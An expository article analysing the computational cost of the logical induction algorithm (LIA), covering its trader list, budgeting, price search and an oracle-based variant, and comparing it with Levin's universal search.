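# The Running Time of Logical Inductors Compared With the Traders They Defeat

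## What a logical inductor must do and how its running time is counted

Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences that one cannot yet prove or refute. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor is a reasoner that publishes a list of probabilities and keeps revising it forever. The theory treats each probability as a price at which programs may bet against the reasoner. It requires only that no fast program can win unlimited money from these bets while risking only a limited amount.

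The 2016 paper contains an algorithm that meets the requirement but is extremely slow. It needs far more computing steps to produce one list of probabilities than the programs it defeats need to produce their bets. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how the running time of logical inductors relates to the speed at which they learn.

### Uncertainty about facts of logic

Anyone with a computer can find out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. For someone who has not done the calculation, a sensible probability that it is would be about 10%.

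Ordinary probability theory rules this answer out, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In logic, any statement implies a true one, so if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be as sure of the digit, and of every other fact of arithmetic, as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who recognized it in 1950.

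The hard part of logical induction is giving sentences good probabilities before they are proved or disproved. Getting the right probabilities in the end is easy, since a program could give every sentence probability 0, search through all possible proofs, and raise a sentence to 1 when it finds a proof. A logical inductor should do better. If distant digits of pi are hard to predict, its probability for each possible value of such a digit should settle near 10% and stay there until it has the resources to calculate the digit. And if some easily described pattern generates only true sentences, the inductor should learn to give new sentences of that pattern high probabilities well before it has their proofs.

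### Prices, theorems and traders

The theory divides time into numbered *days*. On day n the reasoner publishes a *price* for each sentence φ, a rational number between 0 and 1, written Pₙ(φ). At a price of 0.6, a trader can buy a share in φ from the reasoner, or sell one to it, for 60 cents. The share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise.

A *deductive process* is a computable procedure that releases theorems day by day. On day n it outputs a finite set of sentences Dₙ, which contains the previous day's set. In the standard example, Dₙ holds all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most n characters.

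A *plausible world* on day n is any assignment of true or false to all sentences that makes everything in Dₙ true and respects the rules for "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives. These conditions are weak, so a world in which 1 + 1 = 2 is false stays plausible until the deductive process releases something that contradicts it by propositional logic alone. But no plausible world ever makes both φ and its negation ¬φ true.

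A *trader* is a program that takes the day number n and outputs a trading strategy. The strategy lists sentences and gives a formula for how many shares of each to buy, where a negative number means a sale. The formulas may use any prices up to and including day n, along with rational constants, and may combine them by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two values, and a safe form of division, 1/max(1, x).

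Every formula of this kind is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the trade. The theory needs continuity to handle cases such as a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader that bought χ below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would trade at every price, so the reasoner could never find a price at which the trader did nothing. A continuous rule that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

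A trader is *efficiently computable*, or e.c., if some polynomial in n bounds the time it takes to output its strategy for day n. The polynomial is in n itself, not in the number of digits of n, so a trader with the bound n² has a million steps on day 1,000. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time because it is mathematically convenient. They write that a stricter limit, such as n² steps for every trader, would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the theory, add that the choice is not crucial to the definition.

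### Exploitation and the criterion

Suppose the reasoner prices φ at 50 cents and ¬φ at 30 cents every day. (The figures are made up, but Garrabrant and colleagues describe this sort of trade.) Each day, a trader buys one share of each for a total of 80 cents. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in any plausible world, so each pair is worth $1 and the trader gains 20 cents. After 10 days the trader is $2 ahead, and after 1,000 days $200. The trader needs no information about φ, and the strategy works even if the deductive process never settles whether φ is true.

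The general definition works the same way. Take everything a trader has bought, sold, paid and received through day n, and value it in a world W that is plausible on day n. Doing this for every day and every plausible world gives a set of dollar amounts:

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }

Here Tᵢ is the trade that the day-i strategy makes at the actual prices, including the cash. The trader *exploits* the prices if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. In the example the set is 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and so on, so the trader exploits the prices.

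The lower bound matters more when a trader has to wait for proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader that buys one share a day. If the theorem is first proved on day 100, then by day 99 the trader has spent $49.50 on shares that are still worthless in some plausible worlds. On day 100 every share becomes worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is $50 ahead, and it gains another 50 cents each day after that. It never stood to lose more than $49.50 and its profit keeps growing, so it exploits the prices. A trader that bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, might profit on every batch and still not exploit the prices, because the amount it stands to lose grows without limit.

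A market, meaning a computable sequence of daily prices, satisfies the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process if no e.c. trader exploits it relative to that process. A logical inductor is a market that satisfies this criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable one exists for every deductive process.

Ten years later, Levine (2026) describes much the same theory in *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction to the field for mathematicians, with sentences priced like stocks, a slow deductive process, and the condition that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. His example is a program that can read another program's source code and needs a probability that the other will cooperate before it has a proof either way. Levine presents logical induction as a precise way for a "computationally bounded agent" to update its confidence.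 However, the polynomial bound applies to the traders, and the criterion puts no limit on the reasoner's running time beyond computability.

### Which steps count

The comparison is between the number of steps the reasoner takes to output its day-n prices and the number a given trader takes to output its day-n strategy. The reasoner's *overhead* is the first number divided by the second. It depends on the trader and usually on the day. For example, if a reasoner took 2ⁿ steps and a trader took n², the reasoner would take about 10 times as many steps as the trader on day 10 and about 450 billion times as many on day 50.

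What keeps the trader's number small is that a trader only writes down a rule. A continuous version of the trader in the 80-cent example would output, for both φ and ¬φ, the formula

max(0, 1 − Pₙ(φ) − Pₙ(¬φ))

At prices of 0.5 and 0.3, this comes to a fifth of a share of each. The trader only writes the formula, leaving the prices as symbols, and never calculates this amount. The formula takes a handful of characters plus the digits of n, so the trader's running time is the same however long the reasoner takes to compute the prices.

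The same method works for traders that depend on the whole history of prices. To prove that a logical inductor's prices converge, Garrabrant and colleagues build a trader that buys shares of a sentence when their price is low and sells them when it is high, never holding more than one share. Its trades on day n depend on the prices of every earlier day, but 3n + 2 equations define its first n strategies, and the trader can write out these equations in polynomial time without computing any prices.

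A slow deductive process does not prevent a trader from running in polynomial time either. Another trader must determine which of its past bets the released theorems have settled, and checking this may take very long. On day n, it therefore runs each check for at most n steps and treats the bet as open if the check has not finished. It detects some settled bets late, but its running time stays polynomial.

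All the expensive work falls to the reasoner, who must produce actual numbers, and numbers that leave the traders' formulas with little or nothing to gain. (The known algorithm, LIA, searches for prices that do this against a weighted sum of more and more traders.)

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor still satisfies the criterion if its prices are changed on finitely many days. A program could therefore price every sentence at 0 for the first billion days, using almost no computation, and still be a logical inductor if it used a logical inductor's prices from then on. The comparison therefore depends only on how the running time grows as n increases.

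### Why a day is not a unit of time

Much of the literature describes logical inductors in terms that suggest speed. The central example is the theorem that, for any efficiently computable sequence of provable sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, the price of φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the deductive process does not prove φₙ until much later. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this by saying that the inductor "outpaces" deduction.

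The reasoner outpaces deduction when time is counted in days. Whether it also does so in computing steps depends on how many steps each day takes. In an invented example, the proof of φₙ appears on day 2ⁿ, the deductive process takes m² steps to list its theorems for day m, and the reasoner takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps to price sentences on day n. For n = 10, deduction reaches the proof on day 1,024, after about a million steps. The reasoner reaches day 10 only after more than 10³⁰⁸ steps, so waiting for the proof would be a far faster way to find out whether φ₁₀ is true.

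The day number is an index, and changing it doesn't change the prices. The Alignment Forum post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* contains a theorem that keeping only the days numbered 2^(2ⁿ) of an ordinary logical inductor gives one that withstands exponential-time traders.

### Time per day, days to learn, and profit

A logical inductor can be slow in three ways. It can take a long time to compute one day's prices, its prices can take many days to reflect a pattern, and a trader can make a lot of money before the inductor stops it. The overhead concerns the first of these. Improving one need not improve the others.

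The number of days is the hardest quantity to see in the definitions. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor learns a sequence of sentences "in a timely manner" if the sentences' day-n prices approach the right values. Formally, for every margin of error ε there is a day N after which the price of φₙ on day n is always within ε of its target. The definition puts no limit on N, so a reasoner that takes until day 10¹⁰⁰ to notice a pattern still counts as learning it in a timely manner.

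There is also no general way to compute a limit on how long a logical inductor will take to price a theorem close to 1. Suppose a computable function f took a sentence φ and a margin ε and returned a day after which the price of φ would always exceed 1 − ε, provided φ was a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a computer could then use f to decide whether any given sentence is provable. It would search for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for a margin ε and a day later than f(φ, ε) on which the price of φ is still 1 − ε or less. If φ is a theorem, the first search will succeed and the second cannot. Otherwise only the second will succeed, because a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence settles somewhere below 1. No procedure can decide provability for a theory strong enough to describe computations, so f cannot exist.

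This argument holds however much time the reasoner spends on each day. Extra computation per day can still help the reasoner learn some patterns sooner. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a tradeoff between running time and speed of convergence, but they do not quantify it.

The criterion forbids unlimited profit but permits any finite amount. If the prices of φ and ¬φ sum to 0.8 for 1,000 days and to exactly 1 ever after, the trader in the earlier example makes $200. Even a billion days at 0.8, which would cost the reasoner $200 million, would satisfy the criterion. LIA does limit each trader's profit. The figure is not in the 2016 paper, but its bounds imply that from day k onwards the kth trader on LIA's list gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, if it never risks as much as b dollars. For the twentieth trader, the limit is about $6.3 million if it always risks less than one dollar.

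Garrabrant and colleagues list efficiency among the properties of a good method and state that theirs lacks it. They call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and refer elsewhere to its "abysmal runtime". They wrote their definitions to make the theorems clear rather than to make the algorithm fast, and they give no formula for LIA's running time. They note that it depends heavily on the order in which LIA lists the traders and the order in which it tries candidate prices, and the construction specifies neither order.

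## One day of the standard algorithm and what each step costs

On day n, LIA builds one large trader out of the first n programs on a list, and then searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues divide the work among three subroutines. *Budgeter* limits how much each trader can lose, *TradingFirm* adds the limited traders together into the combined trader, and *MarketMaker* finds the prices. In symbols:

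LIAₙ = MarketMakerₙ( TradingFirmₙ(LIA₁, …, LIAₙ₋₁), LIA₁, …, LIAₙ₋₁ )

Each day's prices depend on the prices of every earlier day. The operation counts below are for day n alone and assume that the reasoner has stored its earlier prices and the traders' earlier strategies. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that each step finishes but don't count its operations, so these counts and the numerical examples are derived from their definitions.

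### Running the first n traders

LIA must eventually take every e.c. trader into account, but no procedure can tell in general whether a program always finishes in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore give each program a time limit. They list all pairs (M, f), where M is a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer program) and f is a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. On day n, LIA runs M on input n for at most f(n) steps. If M outputs a valid trading strategy in that time, the pair makes that trade, and otherwise it makes no trade.

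The list therefore contains only e.c. traders. It contains all of them because each trader's program is paired somewhere on the list with a polynomial that gives it enough time.

The kth pair starts trading on day k, so n pairs are active on day n. Running them takes at most

f₁(n) + f₂(n) + … + fₙ(n)

steps, apart from the extra work of simulating one machine on another. Many of the pairs are useless, since their machines run forever or output nonsense, but LIA still has to run them until they stop or reach their limits.

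The size of the sum depends on how soon large polynomials appear. If the kth pair has a limit of nᵏ steps on day n, the limits add up to about 11 billion steps on day 10 and about 10²⁶ on day 20. On day 1,000,000, the last limit alone has about six million digits.

A different order is far cheaper. It is enough to use the limits n + 1, n² + 2, n³ + 3 and so on, because every polynomial stays below one of these for all n. The list can also hold back the limit of degree d until position 2^(2ᵈ), and fill the gaps with copies of a trader that does nothing. Degree 4 then first appears at position 65,536, and degree 5 at position 4,294,967,296. On day 1,000,000 no trader may run for more than about 10²⁴ steps, and all of them together take at most about 10³⁰. In general the total is at most about n × n^(log log n), with logarithms to base 2, which is barely superpolynomial. (The delay makes LIA's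 limit on the profit of a late trader enormous.)

No ordering of the list keeps the total below a fixed polynomial. For every degree d, the list contains a machine that takes nᵈ steps, paired with a limit that lets it finish. Once that pair is active, LIA takes at least nᵈ steps a day to run it.

### Keeping each trader within a budget

LIA puts each trader on a budget before adding the traders together, because otherwise one trader's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited profit.

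Budgeter takes a trader, a budget of b dollars and the prices of earlier days. If the trader's holdings were worth −b dollars or less in some plausible world on an earlier day, Budgeter cancels today's trade. Otherwise it multiplies the trade by the smallest value, over all worlds W that are plausible today, of

1 / max( 1, loss(W) / money(W) )

Here money(W) is b plus the value in W of the trader's earlier trades, and loss(W) is what today's trade would lose in W. For example, a trader with a budget of $1 whose earlier trades are worth −60 cents in some world has 40 cents left there. If today's trade would lose 80 cents in that world, the formula gives 1/max(1, 80/40) = 1/2, so Budgeter halves the trade, or cuts it further if the ratio of loss to money is higher in another world.

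A budgeted trader never falls below −b dollars in any plausible world. If the original trader always stays above that level, Budgeter doesn't change its trades. So if a trader exploits the prices, some budgeted version of it does too.

Budgeter is the only part of LIA that uses the theorems from the deductive process. The trader from the 80-cent example shows why it needs them. In an impossible world where both φ and ¬φ are false, that trader loses 80 cents a day. If Budgeter counted that world as possible, it would let a trader with a budget of $1 make its full trade on day 1, a quarter of it on day 2 and none afterwards, which would end the trader's risk-free profit.

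To avoid this, Budgeter must determine which worlds are plausible. A world assigns truth values to infinitely many sentences, but only the sentences the trader has traded so far affect its holdings. If it has traded m sentences, Budgeter has 2ᵐ assignments to check. Even a very simple trader that bets on a new digit of pi every day, starting on day 1, has traded 30 sentences by day 30, which gives about a billion assignments. By day 100 there are about 10³⁰. Every list includes some trader of this kind, so Budgeter takes exponential time however slowly the list introduces large polynomials.

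The scaling factor adds to the problem because it depends on today's loss, which depends on prices that do not exist yet, so Budgeter has to produce it as a formula. Budgeter can use actual numbers for earlier trades, but it needs a separate expression for today's loss in each plausible world. It combines these expressions by taking their minimum, written using max and multiplication by −1. The output can therefore contain up to 2ᵐ expressions, and MarketMaker has to evaluate it at every set of prices it tries.

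Testing whether one assignment is plausible can also take a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues try every combination of truth values for the *prime sentences* in Dₙ, which are the sentences not built from shorter ones with "and", "or", "not" and the like. In the standard example, Dₙ holds the theorems with proofs of at most n characters, and both the number of theorems and the number of prime sentences in them can grow exponentially with n. Trying every combination would then take double-exponential time, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ. A deductive process that released the same theorems more slowly would avoid this double-exponential time.

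Budgeter could sometimes avoid checking every assignment. If a trader bets only on sentences with no logical connection to one another or to the theorems, its worst possible loss is the sum of its worst losses on each sentence. The problem is harder when the sentences are connected. To tell whether a trader that owns a share of ψ could lose its money, Budgeter must determine whether any plausible world makes ψ false. This is a version of the satisfiability problem, which no known algorithm always solves in polynomial time.

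### Adding up the budgeted traders

LIA does not know in advance how large a budget a trader needs, so it uses every whole number of dollars. The combined trader is the sum, over all traders k and all budgets b, of

2^(−k−b) × (trader k with a budget of b dollars)

With these weights, all the budgeted traders together can lose at most $2. If any one of them made unlimited profit, the combined trader would too, because it would make a fixed fraction of that profit minus at most $2. So if LIA keeps the combined trader's profit limited, no e.c. trader can exploit the prices.

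On day n, LIA can reduce the infinite sum to finitely many terms. Traders after the nth have not started yet, so they contribute nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues also compute a number Cₙ larger than everything that any of the first n traders could have bought, sold, paid and received through day n, at any prices. A budget above Cₙ cannot limit any of these traders through day n. For each trader, LIA can therefore replace all the larger budgets with a single copy of the original trader, with weight 2^(−k−Cₙ). That leaves n × Cₙ budgeted traders and n unbudgeted ones.

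For cautious traders, Cₙ is small. If none of the first 20 traders could ever trade more than one share a day, each trader's shares and cash would total at most 40 by day 20. Setting C₂₀ to 41 then gives a sum of 840 terms.

Other traders make Cₙ enormous. A strategy may define a variable on one line and use it on the next, which saves space when a formula depends on many earlier prices. It also allows repeated squaring:

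v₁ = 2, v₂ = v₁ × v₁, v₃ = v₂ × v₂, …

Squaring 2 ten times gives 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. A trader can specify a purchase of this many shares of a sentence in only about a dozen short lines, but LIA must set Cₙ higher than that number and include a separate term for every whole number of dollars up to Cₙ. In general, Cₙ can be double-exponential in the length of a strategy.

A small change to the construction removes most of these terms. Suppose LIA used only the budgets 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and gave trader k with a budget of 2ⁱ dollars the weight 2^(−k) × 4^(−i). The total possible loss would still be $2, and every trader with limited losses would still have a large enough budget somewhere in the sum. The trader with ten squarings would then need about a thousand budgets instead of more than 10³⁰⁸. (This change does not help with evaluating the strategy. Squaring a price of 3/4 ten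 times, for instance, gives a fraction with a 617-digit denominator.)

### Why suitable prices exist

MarketMaker now takes the combined trader's strategy for day n and must find prices at which the resulting trade gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. These limits add up to at most $1 over all days, so the combined trader can never make more than that.

The proof that such prices exist starts with a rule for adjusting any set of prices between 0 and 1. The rule adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell. It then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that adding shares to prices makes no financial sense, but the rule always produces another set of prices between 0 and 1.

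Brouwer's fixed point theorem implies that any continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. If the combined trader buys a sentence at these prices, its price must already be $1, or the rule would have raised it. If the trader sells a sentence, its price must already be $0, or the rule would have lowered it. A sentence is worth between $0 and $1 in every world, so the combined trader cannot gain in any world by buying at $1 or selling at $0.

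The fixed point may include irrational prices, but LIA publishes only rational ones. There are rational prices arbitrarily close to the fixed point, and those close enough keep the trader's largest possible gain below 2⁻ⁿ, because that gain is at most 0 at the fixed point and changes continuously with the prices.

The argument fails without continuity. In a comment on the blog post *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016), Oscar Cunningham gives the example of a trader whose bets switch sides at a probability of 60%.

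Suppose such a trader bought one share at any price below 60 cents and sold one at 60 cents or above. At 59 cents it gains 41 cents if the sentence is true, and at 60 cents it gains 60 cents if the sentence is false. Its largest possible gain is more than 40 cents at every price. MarketMaker would search forever on day 2, because it needs a price that limits this gain to 25 cents. If the trader instead moves steadily from buying one share at 59 cents to selling one at 61 cents, it trades nothing at 60 cents, and MarketMaker can use that price.

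Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point. Applying the adjustment over and over may never reach it. For instance, suppose the trader buys 3 × (0.75 − p) shares at price p, so the fixed point is 0.75. Starting from a price of 0.5, the adjustment gives 1, then 0.25, then 1 again, and continues to alternate between these two forever. (Finding fixed points is hard in general, even with much better methods.)

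### Searching for the prices

MarketMaker finds its prices by brute force. It goes through all finite lists of rational prices in some order, works out the trade at each, checks the gain in every world, and stops at the first list that passes. The search always ends because some list near the fixed point passes, and the search eventually reaches it.

To see how long this can take, suppose the combined trader buys 0.75 − p shares of one sentence at price p, so it buys below 0.75 and sells above it. At a price of 0.5 it buys a quarter of a share, which gains $0.125 if the sentence is true and loses $0.125 if it is false. On day 3 MarketMaker allows a gain of up to 2⁻³, which is exactly 0.125, so 0.5 passes even though it is far from the fixed point of 0.75.

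By day 20 the limit has fallen to 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth of a dollar. A price now passes only if it is no more than about 3.8 millionths below 0.75 or 1.3 millionths above it, a range about 5 millionths wide.

Suppose the combined trader does the same with ten sentences. Every price must fall within an interval of this width, so fewer than one price vector (a list of ten prices, one per sentence) in 10⁵² can pass. The true share is smaller, about one in 3 × 10⁵⁹, because the ten gains together must stay within the limit. For each vector, MarketMaker checks 2¹⁰ = 1,024 worlds. Even if one vector in 10⁵² passed, a computer that tested a trillion random vectors per second would need more than 10³² years on average to find one.

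These numbers assume a blind search. If MarketMaker instead tries fractions with small denominators first, in the order 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, it finds 3/4 on the seventh attempt. With ten sentences, it could try all vectors of whole-number prices, then halves, then thirds, then quarters. It would find the fixed point after testing fewer than 11 million vectors, which an ordinary computer could do quickly.

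MarketMaker could reduce the work further by pricing each sentence separately. The trade in each sentence depends only on that sentence's price, so ten searches of seven fractions each are enough, for a total of 70 attempts with two worlds to check in each.

MarketMaker doesn't need to check every world, even when the sentences can't be priced separately. Its worlds include impossible ones, so it can choose each sentence's truth value independently. If the trader buys t shares of a sentence at price p, the most it can gain on that sentence is the larger of t × (1 − p) and −t × p. Adding these amounts over all m sentences gives the trader's maximum gain across all 2ᵐ worlds. For ten sentences, this replaces 1,024 sums with one. Budgeter can't use this shortcut because it must exclude worlds that are not plausible.

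### When a better order is not enough

The fraction 3/4 was easy to find because its denominator is small. If the trader instead buys 1/2 − p² shares, the fixed point is the square root of 1/2, about 0.7071, which is irrational. On day 20, the first fraction to pass, in order of denominator, is 408/577. MarketMaker would have to test about 100,000 fractions to reach it.

With ten such sentences, a search through all vectors with a common denominator would test more than 10²⁹ vectors without success before reaching denominator 577. Ten separate searches would be much shorter. If each sentence may use a tenth of the allowed gain, the first fraction to pass is 1393/1970, and each search tests about 1.2 million fractions.

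The width of the acceptable interval also depends on how sharply a trader responds to prices. On day 20, the interval is 128 times narrower for the trader that moves from buying to selling between 59 and 61 cents than for the trader that buys 0.75 − p shares.

Repeated squaring can make a trade respond far more sharply to the price. Suppose a trader with a fresh budget of $1 tries to buy 2¹⁰²⁴ × (1/2 − p²) shares at price p. If p is a fraction with a denominator below 10¹⁵⁰, 1/2 and p² differ by more than 10⁻³⁰¹, so the order is still for more than ten million shares. Budgeter scales this down to risk at most $1, but the trader could still gain tens of cents. The limit on that gain on day 20 is a millionth of a dollar, so the trade is far too profitable even after it is multiplied by the largest weight, 1/4. If this were the only trader, MarketMaker would have to find a price whose denominator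 has more than 150 digits.

The full algorithm can also rarely search for each sentence's price separately. The trade in one sentence may depend on the price of another, as in the 80-cent example, where the trader compares the prices of φ and ¬φ. Even when a trader's original bets are independent, a change in one price can change the size of all its trades, because the budget scales them by a factor that depends on the trader's total possible loss.

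### Why the running time is underspecified

Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA's running time "underspecified". Their proof works with the traders and the rational prices listed in any computable order, as long as both lists are complete.

This freedom allows extremely slow versions of LIA. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, the list of traders could pair a machine that never stops with the limit g(1), then again with g(2), and so on, leaving every other position for the remaining traders. These limits are allowed because a constant counts as a polynomial. On days when such a pair joins, LIA wastes that many steps running it. The list of prices could also put a googol fractions below 0.1 before the first fraction above it. No computable function can therefore limit the running time of every version of LIA. An upper limit makes sense only once the orders of the traders and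 prices are fixed.

The search order affects the prices as well as the running time. In the example with one sentence, a search that tries small denominators first would publish 0.5 on day 3, because 0 and 1 both fail and 0.5 comes next. A search that tried 0.75 first would publish 0.75 instead. Both versions satisfy the logical induction criterion.

The algorithm's early prices can be rough. Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* implements the algorithm and, according to its description, puts simplicity before efficiency. In its sample run of two updates, every printed price is either 0 or 1. After the first update, "the sky is blue" has a price of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has a price of 0, although the second follows from the first. After the second update, the two prices are swapped. MarketMaker accepts such prices whenever they leave the current combined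 trader with little enough to gain.

### Checking estimates of the total

Cunningham's comment on Yuan makes one of the weakest general claims about LIA's speed, that the combined trader is computable but not efficiently computable. This is true for every order of the traders, because running the traders alone eventually takes longer than any polynomial time bound.

Stronger statements need to specify which quantity the running time is exponential in. A double-exponential estimate of about 2^(2ⁿ) steps on day n is too low if an implementation of LIA writes out the budgets as Garrabrant and colleagues define them. A polynomial-time trader can write n² lines of repeated squaring on day n, which makes Cₙ larger than 2^(2^(n²)), and the combined trader has at least one term for every budget up to Cₙ. The list also includes traders that do the same with n³ lines, n⁴ lines and so on, so the time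 eventually exceeds 2^(2^(nᵈ)) for every fixed d. Using only the budgets 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on removes this reason for the double exponential.

The estimate is different for the world check in Budgeter. If the list of traders brings in large polynomials as slowly as in the example above, each trader can have traded at most a barely superpolynomial number of sentences by day n. The number of assignments is then at most 2 to that power, which is eventually more than 2^(nᵈ) for every fixed d but less than 2^(2ⁿ). With the limits nᵏ, it could be more than 2^(2ⁿ). So "double-exponential" might be too low, too high or about right, depending on the step and the order of the traders.

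Nesting loops multiplies their step counts, so treating each loop as another level of exponent overstates the algorithm's running time. MarketMaker goes through a great many price vectors, checks 2ᵐ worlds for each, and for each world evaluates a formula that may contain 2ᵐ expressions. Three nested loops of 2ᵐ steps each take 2³ᵐ steps, which is still a single exponential in m. A tower of exponents arises only when an exponential quantity appears in an exponent, as happens with repeated squaring or with exponentially many prime sentences.

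The 2^(2ⁿ) in *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* is a day number, so it gives no estimate of running time.

### Which costs come from the choice of method

*Bounded Oracle Induction*, an online post, rebuilds logical induction around an oracle, an imaginary device that takes a randomized program and a number p and reports in a single step whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Comparing this design with LIA helps to distinguish the tasks LIA must perform from the particular methods it uses.

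The oracle version gives all its traders the same time limit f(t) on day t, instead of listing pairs of machines and polynomials. According to the post, no trader that runs in less time than f(t) can exploit the prices. If f is barely superpolynomial, this covers every polynomial-time trader. The inductor also draws its trader and budget at random, choosing a budget of b dollars with probability about 2^(−b), so it never has to write out the weighted sum.

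The oracle performs most of the computations that take LIA exponential time. To check whether a formula with n variables is satisfiable, the inductor queries the oracle about a program that picks an assignment at random. If a satisfying assignment exists, the program finds one with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ, so the inductor queries whether the probability is greater than 2^(−n−1). It checks budgets similarly, using a program that picks a random day and a random world and tests whether the trader has lost too much there. The oracle also takes over the search for prices, since it answers queries about the inductor's own probabilities.

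Let l(t) be the number of the furthest bit that the inductor considers on day t. The post then gives the required strength of the oracle, which is the running time it must allow for the programs it answers questions about, as

O( l(t)³ + t³ l(t)² + l(t) f(t) + f(t) log f(t) )

For moderate choices of l and f, this is far from exponential. But no one has such an oracle, and replacing it with an ordinary program could bring back all the exponential running time. The traders in the post also differ somewhat from those in the 2016 theory, and whether its inductor has all the same properties depends on a conjecture the post leaves open. Like LIA, the design has to limit the traders' time, enforce budgets and find stable prices, but it doesn't need a list of polynomials, a cutoff Cₙ or a search through every fraction.

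The table shows how much computation LIA requires as written. The third column lists only what LIA's correctness proof depends on, and other logical inductors might not need the same things.

| Step on day n | Cost and its cause | What the proof needs | What the construction chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the traders | f₁(n) + … + fₙ(n) steps, because n programs run up to their limits | Every e.c. trader must join eventually, so the total outgrows every polynomial | The order of the list, which decides whether the total is barely superpolynomial or far larger |
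| Budget each trader | Up to 2ᵐ assignments for m traded sentences, plus a test of whether each is plausible | No budgeted trader may lose more than its budget in any plausible world | Checking every assignment, and in the standard example a deductive process that may release exponentially many theorems |
| Add up the traders | About n × Cₙ terms, where repeated squaring can make Cₙ double-exponential in a strategy's length | Every possible loss limit needs a large enough budget, and the total loss must stay limited | A separate budget for every whole number of dollars; doubling the budgets needs only about log Cₙ per trader |
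| Search for prices | No fixed limit, because the order of the search is open; more than 10⁵² random attempts on average in the example with ten sentences | Rational prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ | Trying price vectors blindly, in any order |
| Test each price vector | 2ᵐ worlds for the m sentences in the combined trade, with a formula to evaluate that may itself be exponentially long | The largest possible gain in any world | Checking the worlds one by one; adding the largest gain on each sentence gives the same answer with m terms |

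## Comparison with Levin's universal search

LIA runs a growing list of programs because nobody can say in advance which of them would profit from its prices. In the early 1970s, Leonid Levin worked on the related difficulty of solving a problem about as fast as the best program for it without knowing which program is best. His method, Levin search, is slower than any given program for the problem by at most a constant factor. LIA's overhead has no such limit, but one of its steps can use Levin search.

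### Running every program at once

Levin (1973), in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, considers problems of the form "given x, find a y such that A(x, y) holds", where y is not much longer than x and a fast program can check A. For example, finding a factor of a large number is hard, but checking a proposed factor takes a single division.

Levin states that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and a small added term. His two-page paper contains neither the algorithm nor a proof. Trakhtenbrot (1984), in *Perebor*, a history of Soviet research on exhaustive search, writes that his colleagues in Novosibirsk never knew Levin's algorithm, which is why Sazonov published one of his own in 1980. (One English version of the paper does include proofs, but *The Levin Translation* (2024) explains that the language model Claude supplied them as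 educated guesses.)

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes Levin search, which runs all programs in parallel and gives a program p of length l(p) bits a share 2^(−l(p)) of the computing time. The search checks each output and stops at the first one that passes. The shares add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another.

The bound on the running time follows from the shares. Program p gets one step in every 2^(l(p)), so the search has a solution after at most

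2^(l(p)) × (running time of p on x + time to check its output)

steps. If another program finds a solution earlier, the search ends sooner.

Suppose a 20-bit program finds a factor of some number in 900 steps, and checking the factor takes another 100. Levin search then needs at most 2²⁰ × 1,000 steps, or about a billion. If the program and the check together take a million steps for a larger number, the limit is about a trillion. In both cases, the search takes up to 1,048,576 times as long as the program and the check combined.

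The bound holds for all programs at the same time. If a 20-bit program takes 2ⁿ steps on an n-digit input and a 30-bit program takes n² steps, the shorter program gives the better bound for inputs of up to 18 digits, and the longer one does from 19 digits on (ignoring the checks). The search does not need the crossover point as an input.

An ordinary computer performs one step at a time, so it needs a schedule to run many programs. Hutter describes two schedules from a textbook by Li and Vitányi. SIMPLE gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1213121412131215. Program 3 runs on steps 4, 12, 20 and so on, so a run of five steps finishes on step 36. SEARCH works in phases. In phase i it runs every program shorter than i bits from the beginning, for 2^(i − l(p)) steps. The 20-bit program from the factoring example gets 1,024 steps in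 phase 30, which is enough. Phases 1 through 30 together take fewer than 2³¹ steps, or about 2.1 billion, so starting over in each phase roughly doubles the time.

SIMPLE can be slower than SEARCH by at most a constant factor because, as Hutter points out, SEARCH is itself a program on SIMPLE's list. This holds even though SIMPLE looks much worse for programs late in the list, where program k gets only one step in 2ᵏ.

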